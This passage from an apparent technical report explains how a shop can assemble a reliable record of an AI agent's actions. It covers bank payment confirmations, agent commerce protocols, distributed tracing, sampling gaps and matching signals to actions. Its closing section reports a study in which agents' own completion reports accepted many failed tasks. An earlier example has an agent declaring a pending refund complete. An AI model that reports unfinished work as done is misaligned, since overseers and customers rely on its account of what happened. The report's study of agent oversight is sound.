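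To enforce the duty, Swift measures whether each institution confirms 80% of its weekly payments on time. An institution that falls short gets an orange rating, which turns red if it hasn't recovered within 12 weeks. Other institutions can see these ratings. An institution with a red rating also can no longer search for its own outgoing payments in the free version of the tracker. This penalty is mild but fitting, because a bank that doesn't report to others loses some of the benefit of their reports.

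Ahmed reports in *Countdown to 2027* that receiving institutions mark 74% of transactions as complete. Treasury Today's *G20 goals for enhancing cross-border payments* (2026), a press release from May, repeats the figure. In both cases it comes from Swift, where Ahmed heads the payments scheme. It implies that about a quarter of payments lack this final confirmation. The 74% can't be compared directly with the 80% target, because reports that a payment is on hold or was transferred elsewhere also count toward the target.

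Ahmed reports that 75% of payments reach the receiving institution within ten minutes, but that the final domestic stage, from the customer's bank to her account, takes up about 80% of the average journey time. Regulatory checks, manual processing and limited opening hours cause much of the delay. Arrival at her bank is therefore evidence for the second rung of the ladder, but only the bank's confirmation that it has credited her account is evidence for the third.

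The confirmation includes a code. *Swift GPI tracking*, by Mambu Payments, which makes payment software for banks, lists ACCC as the code for money credited to the recipient. ACSP is less conclusive. With the reason G003, it means the payment is still in progress, and with G001, it means the bank has transferred the payment. The payment company Tazapay warns that tracking can end at ACSP/G001 even though the payout succeeds, which makes this status similar to "relayed" in a delivery status notification.

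If the shop's bank shows ACCC on 21 December, the shop can record "The customer's bank confirmed credit on 21 December". This is better evidence than anything the card refund produced, because it came from the bank that holds her account. But the confirmation doesn't show that she received the full 80 euros, since, as Ahmed acknowledges, intermediary charges and exchange rates reduce some payments along the way. The paid version of the tracker shows these deductions.

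The shop also depends on its own bank to pass the information on. According to Swift, banks that subscribe to the paid service can offer their customers automatic status updates, but the shop cannot query the tracker directly. *Payment tracking and universal confirmations*, from the payment company Currencycloud, warns that the company's tracking data may be incomplete because not every bank has joined gpi. The reliability of a confirmation also depends on how the bank produces it. Some banks enter confirmations by hand, and others upload a file at the end of the day.

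Card refunds don't travel through Swift, so R-52 never had a UETR. Competing organisations can agree to report outcomes to one another if a shared network assigns the duty, measures compliance and publishes the results, as Swift does. Email providers have no comparable obligation to report success.

### What agent shopping protocols return after an order

New protocols for shopping through AI agents also provide for reports after the sale. The agent usually acts for the buyer, and the shop sends the reports. If the lamp customer had bought the lamp through her own shopping agent, the company that runs the agent, which the protocols call the platform, would want to know about her refund.

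The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google and Shopify have implemented, has the most detailed rules. UCP's *Order Capability*, in its version of 25 August 2026, requires the shop to send the platform a signed webhook containing the whole order whenever the order changes. Refunds, returns and disputes appear in a list of "adjustments", each with the status "pending", "completed" or "failed". The platform can also fetch the order at any time, which Shopify's *About orders* suggests as a way to recover from a lost webhook.

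UCP uses public-key signatures, and the platform must also check that the order belongs to the shop that signed. Otherwise one dishonest shop could send false refund notices about another shop's orders.

For the lamp, the shop's software might copy the processor's "succeeded" into the order as "completed" on 5 December, then change it to "failed" on 17 December. UCP doesn't define when a refund counts as completed. The customer's agent could therefore rely on a signed message from the shop and tell her on 5 December that she had her money, when the processor only expected the refund to go through. A shop can avoid this by leaving the adjustment at "pending" until the waiting period ends or the bank confirms the credit.

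The correction could also overwrite the earlier record. UCP recommends that shops add a new adjustment for each change, but it allows shops that keep no history to edit the old one. Shopify's *Order webhooks* tells developers to treat the latest message as the source of truth and not to reconstruct an order from earlier ones. This suits showing a customer the current state of her order but is poorly suited to recording changes, because a platform that keeps only the latest message will have a record of "failed" and lose the evidence that its agent had reason to say "completed". UCP also advises platforms to discard order data they no longer need for active purchases, so an operator that wants the evidence has to decide in advance what to keep and for how long.

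The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and Stripe maintain, works similarly. The shop remains responsible for refunds and disputes, and Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic commerce in production* instructs it to send an order update when the status of either changes. In pkg.go.dev's *acpwebhook* (2026), which documents software for the 17 April 2026 version, refunds and disputes have the same three statuses as in UCP. But Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* still defines a refund object with only a method and an amount, so software built around that object would have no field in which to record that R-52 had failed.

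ACP updates are signed with a shared secret, so they are weaker evidence in a dispute than UCP updates. Use of ACP is also limited. According to the payments company Eco, OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature built on ACP, in March 2026, after about a dozen Shopify merchants had adopted it. Lumar's *ACP*, checked on 17 November 2026, classes the protocol's adoption as "early pilots" and receding. Larger sales channels support UCP, and Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* requires participating merchants to send order updates.

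The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is built around the mandate, a cryptographically signed statement of what the buyer has authorised. A guide on DEV Community lists an extension that adds AP2 mandates to UCP's checkout. If the customer later disputes her agent's purchase of an 80-euro lamp, a mandate could help settle whether she allowed it. But it is signed before the payment, so it can't show whether the money moved or came back. Visa and Mastercard have announced their own schemes, which also concentrate on recognising agents and authorising their purchases. To learn what happens afterwards, the shop and the platform still depend on refund and dispute events and, for bank transfers, on confirmation from the receiving bank.

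## Trace context passed between services

The ticket system's delivery log lists the webhooks about ticket T-18 but doesn't connect them to the agent's tool call. If a colleague had edited the ticket in the same second, the shop might not be able to tell whose edit triggered which webhook. Distributed tracing can make that connection. Services pass an identifier along with each request and record their work under that identifier, so software can later put the records together.

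### Spans and traces

Google was an early large-scale user of the technique. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how the company followed requests through software that many teams had written and that could run on thousands of machines. Dapper's basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation in one service. Spans that share an identifier form a trace. Each span except the first also records the identifier of its parent, the span that led to it, so a trace forms a tree.

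Tracing tools still use this structure. For the closing of ticket T-18, the shop's tracing store might hold these five spans, with each one indented under its parent:

```
10:00:13.02  Agent software: call close_ticket           0.46 s
10:00:13.04    Tool server: handle close_ticket          0.42 s
10:00:13.07      Ticket system: set T-18 to "closed"     0.35 s
10:00:14.00        Ticket system: POST to warehouse      0.30 s, code 200
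10:00:14.00        Ticket system: POST to accounting    10.00 s, no reply
```

The shop runs the agent software and the tool server, which turns the agent's tool calls into requests. The ticket system belongs to a supplier, which in this example has agreed to copy the spans about the shop's tickets into the shop's trace store.

Unlike the delivery log, the last two lines show that both webhooks came from the agent's call and not from a colleague's edit. However, a span records only that an operation ran, how long it took and how it ended, not the state it left behind, so the shop still has to read T-18 again to find out whether it stayed closed.

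### Inside a traceparent header

Services from different companies can only contribute to one trace if they agree on how to write the identifiers. These identifiers are the trace context, and the usual format comes from W3C, an organization that sets standards for the web. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) puts them in an HTTP header called traceparent. If the agent software calls the tool server over HTTP, it might send this one:

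```
traceparent: 00-8f3a5c2e9b7d41060a1f6e3c5d7b9284-a1c40e5f72b89d03-01
```

| Field | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version, 00 | 1 byte | The version of the header's format |
| Trace identifier, 8f3a…9284 | 16 bytes, as 32 characters | The trace to which the request belongs |
| Parent identifier, a1c4…9d03 | 8 bytes, as 16 characters | The sender's current span |
| Flags, 01 | 1 byte | A set of switches. The last bit, "sampled", means that the sender may have recorded its span |

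When a service receives the header, it creates a span of its own and notes the incoming parent identifier. In its outgoing requests it keeps the trace identifier but replaces the parent identifier with that of its current span. The context of the T-18 request changes like this on its way to the warehouse:

| Request | Trace identifier | Parent identifier | Tracestate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software to tool server | 8f3a…9284 | a1c4…9d03 | shop=k7 |
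| Tool server to ticket system | 8f3a…9284 | 5b02…c8a3 | shop=m2 |
| Ticket system to warehouse | 8f3a…9284 | c97e…862f | desk=q9,shop=m2 |

The last column shows a second header, tracestate, in which each tracing tool can store its own data. The agent software and the tool server use the same tracing tool, so the tool server overwrites the first entry. The ticket system uses a different tool, which adds an entry on the left. Tracestate therefore keeps only the latest position in each tracing tool, not a list of every service that handled the request.

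A third header, baggage, carries values that the application chooses. The shop could send "task=lamp-4471" so that every service on the route can see which of the agent's tasks a request came from. Receivers have to be programmed to store the value. Any outside company that gets the header can read it, so it shouldn't contain a customer's email address. W3C forbids tracing tools from putting personal information in the other two headers.

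Unlike R-52 and M-907, the trace identifier is chosen by the shop before it sends the request. But it can't replace an idempotency key, because two attempts to make the same refund can share a trace identifier, and the tracing standard doesn't require the payment service to ignore the second.

Traceparent and tracestate belong to Level 1 of the Trace Context standard, which has been final since 2020. W3C (2023) presented Level 2 as a minor update that mainly adds a flag for random trace identifiers, which is useful for sampling. W3C (2024) published it as a Candidate Recommendation Draft, a late stage of the process. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) gives the end of 2025 as the expected completion date, but a final version doesn't appear to have followed. W3C's *Trace Context Level 3* is an editors' draft with no official standing. The separate standard for baggage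 is also unfinished, and W3C contributors were still revising its size limits in April 2026. Level 1 covers nearly everything the shop needs.

### How agents pass the context on

An agent's tool calls don't always travel over HTTP. A tool server can run on the same computer as the agent software and exchange messages with it directly, so there may be no HTTP header to carry the context. The Model Context Protocol therefore puts it in a part of the message called _meta:

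```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "close_ticket", "arguments": {"ticket": "T-18"},
   "_meta": {"traceparent":
     "00-8f3a5c2e9b7d41060a1f6e3c5d7b9284-a1c40e5f72b89d03-01"}}}
```

Some software already passed trace context in _meta before the protocol mentioned it. The proposal SEP-414 documented the practice and reserved the names traceparent, tracestate and baggage. Under the Model Context Protocol, names in _meta should normally have a prefix, but these three are exempt because a prefix would have broken traces in existing software. The change is part of the July 2026 specification, and the protocol's changelog lists it as minor. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the purpose is for one trace to run from the application through the tool server to whatever the server calls next.

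How much of this is automatic depends on the software development kit (SDK). When both sides use the official Model Context Protocol SDK for Python, the client adds the context and the server reads it, but the developer must still choose where to send the spans. The Ruby SDK passes the three values to the developer, who must connect them to a tracing tool, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*.

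The PHP kit shows that a call can arrive with one traceparent in _meta and a different one in the HTTP header. Model Context Protocol then gives priority to the copy in _meta, because it belongs to that one call. If a gateway between the agent and the tool server records a span but updates only the HTTP header, the tool server will attach its span directly to the agent's, and the gateway's span will look like a side branch.

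The July revision also makes the trace identifier more useful after a lost connection. If a reply breaks off, the client can no longer resume it and has to send the request again with a new request id. The two requests have different ids in the log, but a shared trace identifier would show that they came from the same task, which could help someone investigating why there were two refunds.

OpenTelemetry, the monitoring project, defines what the spans should contain. Its conventions for agents and for the Model Context Protocol standardize the names of fields such as the method and the tool, so different tracing tools can interpret them. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, notes that the protocol's conventions are still at the "Development" stage. The names may change, so an organization that keeps spans for years should store the version of the conventions with them.

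OpenObserve also notes that when a tool fails, it can return its error flag inside an otherwise successful reply. A tracing tool that checks only whether a reply arrived would mark the span for a close_ticket call as successful even if the ticket system had rejected the change.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for one agent to give tasks to another, commonly runs over HTTP, so agents can send the W3C Trace Context headers. Each task also has an identifier, under which the second agent reports its status and results. But A2A deliberately doesn't require the second agent to reveal its tools or reasoning, so the first agent gets a result but no spans.

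### Queues, delayed jobs and webhooks

The ticket system puts its webhooks in a queue and answers the agent's request, and another program picks them up a moment later to send them. By then the request that carried the traceparent header has ended. Dash0, another monitoring company, calls this the hardest case for passing the context on, and its remedy is to save the traceparent inside the queued job.

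The ticket system has to keep that copy for every retry too. If each retry to the accounting service uses the saved context, the shop's trace eventually contains all eight attempts and lasts more than 27 hours. If the ticket system discards the context after the first attempt, the trace contains one timeout, and the other seven failures are in separate traces.

A job that combines several requests has several causes, but a traceparent header has room for only one parent. For example, the ticket system might send the accounting service one notice about all the tickets closed in an hour. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to other traces for such cases. Without those links, the trace for T-18 might end at the queue, or the whole batch might appear to be the work of one agent.

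CloudEvents, a common format for describing events, has an optional tracing extension that stores traceparent and tracestate in the event itself. The HTTP headers change at every hop, but the copy in the event keeps the event's starting context. If a relay received the warehouse's notice and forwarded it an hour later, the stock system could still read the ticket system's span ID from the event.

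A copy of the trace context in a webhook's body is also better protected, because the Standard Webhooks signature covers the body but not the traceparent header. A relay could replace the header and the signature would still match, but any change to the copy in the body would make the signature check fail.

Physical steps break a trace. The customer posts the lamp back, and on Tuesday a warehouse worker scans the parcel. The scan starts a new trace unless the warehouse saved the old context in its record of the expected return. In practice, a ticket number on the return label is a better way to connect the scan to the agent's refund.

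### The caller gets no spans back

Each request carries a trace identifier to the next service, but each service's spans go to whatever store its operator has chosen. The traceparent header contains no address to which another company could send its spans. The warehouse therefore receives the shop's trace identifier with the webhook, but the shop learns only that a server returned status 200 after 0.3 seconds, which the delivery log already showed.

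The warehouse may well have recorded a span, under the shop's own identifier, showing that its software added the expected return two seconds later. That span would be evidence for the third rung of the ladder, "delivered", but the shop can't search the database that holds it.

*The State of MCP Observability* (Volkov and Eckel, 2025) demonstrates the difference with an agent that called a web-fetching tool server to read and summarize the top article on Hacker News. When an outside company ran the server, the whole fetch appeared as a single span. When the developer ran the server and sent its spans to the same store as the agent's, the trace showed HTTP requests of about 350 milliseconds, followed by the conversion of the page into plain text. Volkov and Eckel stress that this visibility depends on who controls the server, regardless of where it runs, and the same is true of the shop's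 boundary.

Companies could share their spans voluntarily. As the standard neared completion, the W3C working group suggested that online service providers could record their customers' trace identifiers and give the customers extra spans for those requests. The ticket supplier in the example does this.

Google Cloud's traces may leave out refused calls. Google lists remote tool servers that generate spans for the calls they receive, but only if a request passes checks on who sent it and whether that sender has permission. If an agent tried to read a file it had no right to see, the server would refuse the call and generate no span. The only record of the attempt would be in the agent's own log.

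Some companies return the trace identifier to the customer but keep the record themselves. Gcore runs a content delivery network, which keeps copies of websites' files close to their visitors. It puts a traceparent header in its replies, and customers can quote it to support staff, who use it to find the exact request in Gcore's systems. The shop could try the same with the warehouse, using the trace identifier like the reference number for a card refund, which lets somebody with access look up what the shop can't see. However, no rules like Swift's for banks require the warehouse to answer.

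### Proposals for a reply header

For several years, W3C's drafts included a header for replies called traceresponse. It would have returned the trace identifier, the identifier of the receiving service's span and a set of flags. http.dev's *Traceresponse*, a reference page, reports that the editors removed it in October 2025 before it had reached a published standard, and that hardly anyone had adopted it. In its place, the editors' draft puts the same values in an existing header, Server-Timing, which servers use to report how long their work took:

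```
Server-Timing: trace;desc=00-8f3a5c2e9b7d41060a1f6e3c5d7b9284-e410b7d2935ca68f-01
```

W3C's *Server Timing* (2026), the document that defines the header, is itself still a working draft.

The matching trace identifier in this reply would show the ticket system that the warehouse's server continued the trace, and e410…a68f identifies the server's span. The final 01 means that the server may have recorded the span. The warehouse replies to the ticket system, so the shop would see the header only if the ticket system passed it on. The shop would then know which record to ask for in a dispute, but not what the record contains.

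In *Use server-timing for trace context response*, a GitHub discussion of an early version, a reviewer suggested that callers could log when a server had started a new trace instead of continuing theirs. They would then know where the trace had a gap. The discussion also raised the concern that trace identifiers could help an attacker, so some services will probably choose not to return them.

SEP-2028, a Model Context Protocol proposal that deals with trace context, would copy values from _meta into HTTP headers, according to the protocol's own description. This would help identifiers travel further forward, but it would not bring any spans back.

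### Why services restart traces

A service at the edge of a company's network may discard the incoming trace identifier and generate a new one. The W3C standard permits this and lists several reasons for caution about identifiers from unknown senders.

Accepting trace context from outside callers is a security risk. A service that follows every incoming "sampled" flag lets outsiders decide how much it records, so an attacker could overload it by marking every request as sampled. An attacker could also make a trace useless by sending thousands of unrelated requests under its identifier.

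Tracing companies often charge by the amount of data, so cost is a problem even without an attacker. If a badly configured shop marks all its requests as sampled, the warehouse pays to store the spans.

A shared identifier raises a privacy concern because it lets a company connect requests that would otherwise look separate. The warehouse and the accounting service both receive 8f3a…9284, so they could compare records and tell that the parcel and the refund belonged together. W3C calls such risks theoretical rather than practical and asks companies to restart traces as rarely as they can. It suggests, for example, that a company might restart them only for requests that log users in.

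If the warehouse restarts the trace but stores the old identifier in the first span of the new one, its staff can still find the record when the shop asks. If it discards the old identifier, they need another value to search for, such as the webhook's identifier E-77 or the ticket number. The shop can't tell from outside which the warehouse does, so the webhook should contain an ordinary business identifier as well as the traceparent.

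### What sampling removes

Most tracing systems keep only a sample of spans because storing all of them is expensive. Sigelman and colleagues report that the first production version of Dapper, Google's tracing system, recorded about one request in 1,024. A sample works well for finding slow services, because a problem that affects many requests will soon turn up in it. It works less well as a change record, because the customer with the lamp cares about one refund, which the sample may not include.

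Sampling does more damage when several companies each choose their own sample. Suppose the shop, the ticket system and the warehouse all agree to share their spans, and each keeps 10% of traces at random without regard to the others. The chance that all three keep the same trace is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The chance that none of them keeps it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The rest survive in pieces. For a shop whose agent makes 10,000 refunds a month, the results would be:

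| How the three parties decide | Whole traces | Partial traces | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps 10%, independently | 10 | 2,700 | 7,290 |
| All follow the shop's decision to keep 10% | 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Each applies the same rule to the trace identifier, keeping 10%, 10% and 5% | 500 | 500 | 9,000 |

In the first row, only one in 271 of the traces with any recorded data is complete. Someone who opened a typical trace might find no record from the ticket system, for instance, and wrongly conclude that the agent's request never reached it.

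The "sampled" flag makes the second row possible. The shop decides once whether to record the trace and sets the flag, and the other services follow it. But W3C treats the flag as a recommendation, so a receiver may not follow it if it doesn't trust the caller, if the caller's software has a fault, or if it is too busy to record everything.

The third row depends on the random identifiers that Level 2 adds. If the last seven bytes of a trace identifier are random, they form a random whole number from 0 to 2⁵⁶ − 1. A service can keep a share p of its traces by keeping those whose number is below p × 2⁵⁶. If all three services use this rule, the other two keep every trace that the warehouse keeps, because any number below the 5% limit is also below the 10% limit. The share of traces kept whole is then 5%, the smallest of the three shares, rather than their product, 0.05%. The flag indicates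 that the bytes are random, but it doesn't make the services use the same rule, and W3C notes that tracing companies have not agreed on one.

A service can also wait until a request ends before deciding whether to keep its trace, and then keep only the traces of slow or failed requests. Engineers like this because it saves the traces they are most likely to examine. It works less well as a record of an agent's actions, because an agent's worst mistakes often look like successes. If the agent refunded the wrong customer, every service would respond quickly and without error, and the trace would be among the first discarded. The decision also can't account for spans that arrive after it, so if a store decides whether to keep T-18 after one minute, it will miss the retries to the accounting service that fail the next day.

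The simplest policy for the shop is to keep every trace in which the agent changes something and to sample the rest. Agents make few refunds compared with the number of pages a shop's website serves, so this should add little to the cost of storage. The policy preserves the shop's own spans, and those of the ticket system if the supplier agrees, but the warehouse still decides which of its spans to keep.

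### Missing spans

Traces have gaps even if nobody samples them. W3C describes traces as "often broken", because a service along the way has lost the context or restarted the trace. The gaps differ in how easily a reader can notice them. If the tool server or the ticket system fails to record its part of the work on T-18, the shop might see any of the following:

| What went wrong | What the shop's store shows | Can a reader notice? |
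|---|---|---|
| The tool server passes the header on unchanged and records nothing | The ticket system's span sits directly under the agent's | No, unless the reader knows that a tool server should be there |
| The tool server records a span but loses it before storing it | The ticket system's span names a parent that doesn't exist | Yes |
| The tool server drops the header | One trace ends at the agent software, and the ticket system starts another | Only by finding the second trace |
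| The ticket system doesn't trace its webhooks | The trace ends when T-18 closes | No, because it looks as if no webhooks followed |

Only the loss in the second row leaves a sign in the trace itself, an orphaned span that software can search for and flag. A trace that ends early looks the same as a complete one, so a missing webhook span doesn't show that the ticket system sent no webhook, and the shop has to check the delivery log.

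Google built tracing into libraries that nearly all its programs shared, but this did not cover everything. Sigelman and colleagues counted 40 C++ and 33 Java applications, out of several thousand, whose developers had to pass the context on by hand. A few other programs used communication software that Dapper couldn't trace. The shop doesn't control its suppliers' code the way Google controlled its own, so it should expect a larger share of gaps.

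### Rebuilding a trace from timing

Software can sometimes reconstruct a trace without a shared identifier by comparing when requests began and ended. Suppose the tool server ignored the traceparent header, but the machine it runs on logged its network traffic. The log contains a request from the agent software, open from 10:00:13.04 to 10:00:13.46, and a request to the ticket system, open from 10:00:13.07 to 10:00:13.42. If the tool server was handling nothing else at the time, the first request almost certainly caused the second.

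The match becomes uncertain when requests overlap. If a second agent also had a request open from 10:00:13.00 to 10:00:13.50, the call to the ticket system fits inside both. The software can then compare each request's implied delay with the usual one. If the tool server normally takes about 0.03 seconds to pass on a request, the one that arrived at 10:00:13.04 is the better match, because the other would imply a delay of 0.07 seconds. With hundreds of requests open at once, these differences shrink, and the software will sometimes attribute one agent's change to another. A change record should therefore mark these links as inferred and keep the times used to infer them.

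This method needs the times of both incoming and outgoing requests. The shop has them for its tool server and can get them for the ticket system if the supplier cooperates. For the warehouse, it has only the times of one request and one reply, which is too little to reconstruct anything that happened inside.

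## Combining the signals into one change record

By 19 December, two weeks after the agent refunded the lamp, the shop has a delivery notification from Postbox, a webhook delivery log with nine attempts, four payment events about refund R-52 and a set of spans. To combine these into one change record, the shop's software has to match each signal to one of the agent's actions and interpret signals that never arrive.

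### Matching by identifier

The most reliable method is to look for an identifier that appears both in the signal and in the shop's own records. Some identifiers are narrower than others:

| Signal | Identifier | What it identifies | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery notification | Envelope identifier (ENVID), refund-mail-T18 | One sending of one email | Several recipients of that sending |
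| Read receipt | Message-ID, refund-t18@shop.example | The content of one email | The original and a resent copy |
| Webhook delivery log | Event identifier, E-77 | One event | The two endpoints, and repeated attempts at each |
| Payment event | Refund R-52 or payment P-311 | One refund or one payment | With P-311 alone, two partial refunds of the same payment |
| Span | Trace identifier, 8f3a…9284 | One request and the work that followed from it | Two attempts at the same refund in one trace |

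The agent's log doesn't contain all of these values. For the email, it has only M-907, which the mail service returned, while Postbox's notice has only refund-mail-T18. The shop therefore needs an index that lists every identifier for each action. The shop's software should fill in the index as it sends each request, because nobody can reliably match M-907 to refund-mail-T18 afterwards.

If a signal carries only a broad identifier, the software should attach the signal to whatever that identifier names. Suppose the shop had refunded the lamp in two parts and then received a dispute that included only the payment ID, P-311. The software should attach the dispute to the payment and not guess which refund it concerns.

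Even an exact match doesn't establish a cause. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes software that records what agents do on a computer. When two observations share a request identifier, the software can mark their identity as exact without marking the link as causal. In the shop, a colleague might cancel R-52 from the payment service's website. The resulting event would contain R-52's identifier and belong in R-52's history, but the agent would not have caused it.

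Identifiers also go missing, even within one company. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025, 673 of the 1,133 services behind a large short-video platform lost the identifiers of at least some requests passing through them. Ordinary tests did not catch the problem because the requests still succeeded.

Dang and colleagues also inspected 1,088 calls that seemed to belong to no request. Of these, 15.6% were part of a user's request and had lost their identifiers, while 53.3% were background work or work that engineers had deliberately detached. The researchers told these cases apart by replaying requests and comparing the results with an idle service. The shop can't replay a real refund, so a signal that matches nothing should stay in the record as unmatched.

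### Matching by time alone

Matching signals to actions by time, as software can do with a broken trace, fails quickly as a shop gets busier. With 10,000 refunds a month, spread evenly, the shop makes one about every four minutes. The chance that at least one other refund falls within a window of w minutes is

1 − e^(−0.23w)

or 21% for a window of one minute and 90% for ten minutes. The refund for the lamp would need a much longer window, because the payment service did not report success until 15:40. By then, the shop would have requested about 79 other refunds.

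Clock differences also cause errors. If the payment service's clock runs a few seconds slow, its event can have an earlier timestamp than the request that caused it, and software that looks only for later events will miss the event.

*Nahida* (2023), a paper on a tracing tool, tested the two approaches with many users active at once. Jaeger, which passes identifiers between services, still connected each request to its cause. DeepFlow, which the researchers describe as matching requests by their metadata, reconstructed almost none of the complete requests correctly. The paper's own tool competes with DeepFlow, and the comparison is three years old. Newer methods also compare the content of messages or use known patterns of calls between services, according to *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing* (2026). Comparing content could help the shop too, since an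 amount of 80 euros rules out most other refunds, but several candidates may remain.

### Making a link only when one candidate remains

Wong and Chen's software has a similar problem. An agent reports that it ran a command, and the operating system separately records that a process started, but neither record necessarily identifies the other.

The software keeps the agent's reports and the operating system's observations in separate files and never rewrites them. It stores any links between them in a third file. The shop could do the same with its signals, storing each notice as it arrived and keeping the links elsewhere. If a link later proves wrong, the shop can remove it without changing the original notices.

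To make a link, the software works as follows:

1. It starts at the time of the reported command and searches forward for up to three seconds. It stops sooner if the tool returns a result or the agent issues another command.
2. It lists every process in that period whose program name or arguments fit the command.
3. If the list contains exactly one process, it adds a link and marks it "inferred" and not causal.
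4. If the list is empty or contains several processes, it adds no link.

Each link gets a match quality score between 0.80 and 0.95, but the software never uses it to choose between candidates. Wong and Chen reason that blaming one agent for another's action can do more harm than leaving the cause unknown.

This rule would matter to the shop if the reply to the refund request had gone missing. If the shop's software then searched the payment service for refunds of 80 euros around 10:00 and found two, it should leave the outcome as "unknown", even if one was closer to the time of the request.

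The rule can still give a false result when evidence is missing. Wong and Chen tested it on artificial records. When several processes fitted a command, the software made no link, whereas a version that had to choose the nearest process made false links. When they removed the true process and left only a similar one, the software could link the command to the wrong process. A simpler rule did equally well on the same cases. Wong and Chen give no error counts, so the tests show that this error can happen but not how often.

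The same thing could happen to the lamp customer. Suppose her refund never went through, but a colleague refunded another customer 80 euros at 10:00:30. The search would find exactly one refund and attach it to the wrong order, and the record would wrongly show that she had been refunded.

Wong and Chen's basic collector missed short processes because it takes snapshots at intervals. It caught processes lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs with a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 with one every 500 milliseconds. The shop's software should therefore check that it has a complete list for the period before accepting a single candidate. A full list of refunds from the payment service might qualify, but a log of only a sample of deliveries would not.

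A conclusion drawn from several links is only as strong as the weakest one. Wong and Chen grade evidence this way. If an identifier links the agent to a ticket, but only timing links the ticket to a parcel, the shop should mark the link between the agent and the parcel as inferred.

### Eight failures at the tool boundary

Once the shop has matched its signals, it can compare them to find errors that a single log would miss. Trofimov and Novikov catalogue eight:

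| Failure | How it could happen in the shop | What the combined record might show |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | A refund request times out, the agent repeats it, and both requests take effect | Two refund identifiers for one order |
| Missing effect | The agent treats the timeout as success and closes the ticket, but no refund exists | A closed ticket and no refund under the shop's key |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent reverses a ledger entry without knowing whether the accounting service ever made it | A reversal with no earlier booking |
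| Uncompensated residue | The shop cancels a return after buying a courier label that the courier won't refund | A courier charge on a cancelled return |
| Premature effect | The confirmation email goes out before the refund is certain | An email sent before the refund's waiting period ends |
| Contaminated speculation | One agent reserves a replacement lamp and another promises it to the customer, but the shop then cancels the reservation | A promise that quotes a cancelled reservation |
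| Conflicting effects | The agent and a colleague both edit the same old version of a ticket, so the order of their edits decides the result | Two edits based on one version |
| Phantom compensation | The customer buys another lamp because of an email that the shop later corrects | Usually nothing, unless she tells the shop |

In the first three cases, the agent acts without knowing an outcome. The next three cases arise from how the parts of a task fit together, and the last two from other people or programs. The catalogue leaves out planning errors, such as refunding the wrong customer.

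The lamp refund contains a premature effect, because the agent sent the confirmation while the refund was still pending. Trofimov and Novikov's example of phantom compensation shows why this matters. In it, a supplier acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. The sender's log looks balanced because it shows one offer and one retraction, but the supplier's action remains.

The only general protection is to control when outsiders see an effect. The shop could wait to send the confirmation, or write "we have requested your refund" instead of "we have refunded you". Waiting isn't always possible, though. Trofimov and Novikov acknowledge that a negotiating agent can't learn the other side's reaction without making an offer.

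They also identify four limits on what software can guarantee if it can only call a tool and read the reply:

- **Unknown outcomes.** After a timeout, repeating the refund risks paying twice, and treating it as complete risks not paying at all. Reversing it might undo something that never happened, while abandoning the task might leave a refund in place. Waiting avoids these risks but doesn't settle the outcome.
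- **Conflicting changes.** If two irreversible changes conflict and nothing controls their order, no general method can repair the result.
- **Outside reactions.** Software can't undo what outsiders have already done in response to an effect, as with the supplier.
- **Changes in several tools.** Without help from the tools, software can't ensure that several irreversible changes either all happen or all fail. A crash between the refund and the email, for example, leaves one without the other.

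Trofimov and Novikov derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to later work. Because of the first limit, some entries in a change record will stay "unknown" permanently.

It is also hard to tell in advance what evidence a tool can provide. Trofimov and Novikov queried 9,234 remote servers from the official Model Context Protocol registry as it stood on 27 July 2026, and 4,838 of them returned descriptions of a total of 98,291 tools. The protocol lets a server describe each tool with four optional hints: whether it only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it interacts with the outside world.

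Overall, 74.0% of the tools had at least one hint. One publisher raised that share by supplying 45.0% of the tools and filling in all four hints for every one. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% had at least one hint. Even with all four hints, a caller can't learn from them how to check what happened to a request or how to undo it.

The protocol's experimental "tasks" feature, added in November 2025, partly fills this gap by giving the caller a reference for checking the final status. That reference can also get lost before it reaches the caller. Trofimov and Novikov did not run any of the tools, so some may offer better guarantees than their descriptions suggest. The shop still has to find out for each tool which identifiers it returns, how to query an outcome and how long that outcome can still change.

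### Acknowledgement and read-back compared

A read-back can resolve an unknown outcome if it checks the right condition. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* warns against checking only that a record exists, because an operation that fails halfway can leave an incomplete one. For the lamp, its method would lead to a condition such as:

R-52 exists, and its payment is P-311, and its amount is 80 euros, and its status is "succeeded"

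The check can return true, false or unknown. At 10:01 the refund exists but is pending, so the check returns unknown. The software should check again later.

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) tested how much the choice of evidence matters, using a live data service that stores files at several independently run sites. Seven models performed two tasks, eight times each, giving 56 trials for each condition. One task was to copy a file to a named site, and the other was to delete a file from every site. In a further condition, the researchers delayed copying by 35 seconds, so every delayed copy missed its 30-second deadline, even when all the calls succeeded and the service appeared healthy.

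A separate program checked the sites every three seconds, and its results never reached the agent. Orzechowski and colleagues used its observations as the correct answers and compared five ways of deciding whether a task had succeeded. The table shows how many failed tasks each one accepted:

| How to decide that a task is complete | Copy, 23 failures | Delayed copy, 56 failures | Deletion, 16 failures |
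|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the agent's report | 21 | 37 | 12 |
| Accept if no call or health alarm reports a problem | 14 | 47 | 11 |
| Ask another model to judge the agent's transcript | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Read the state once, when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Check the state until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

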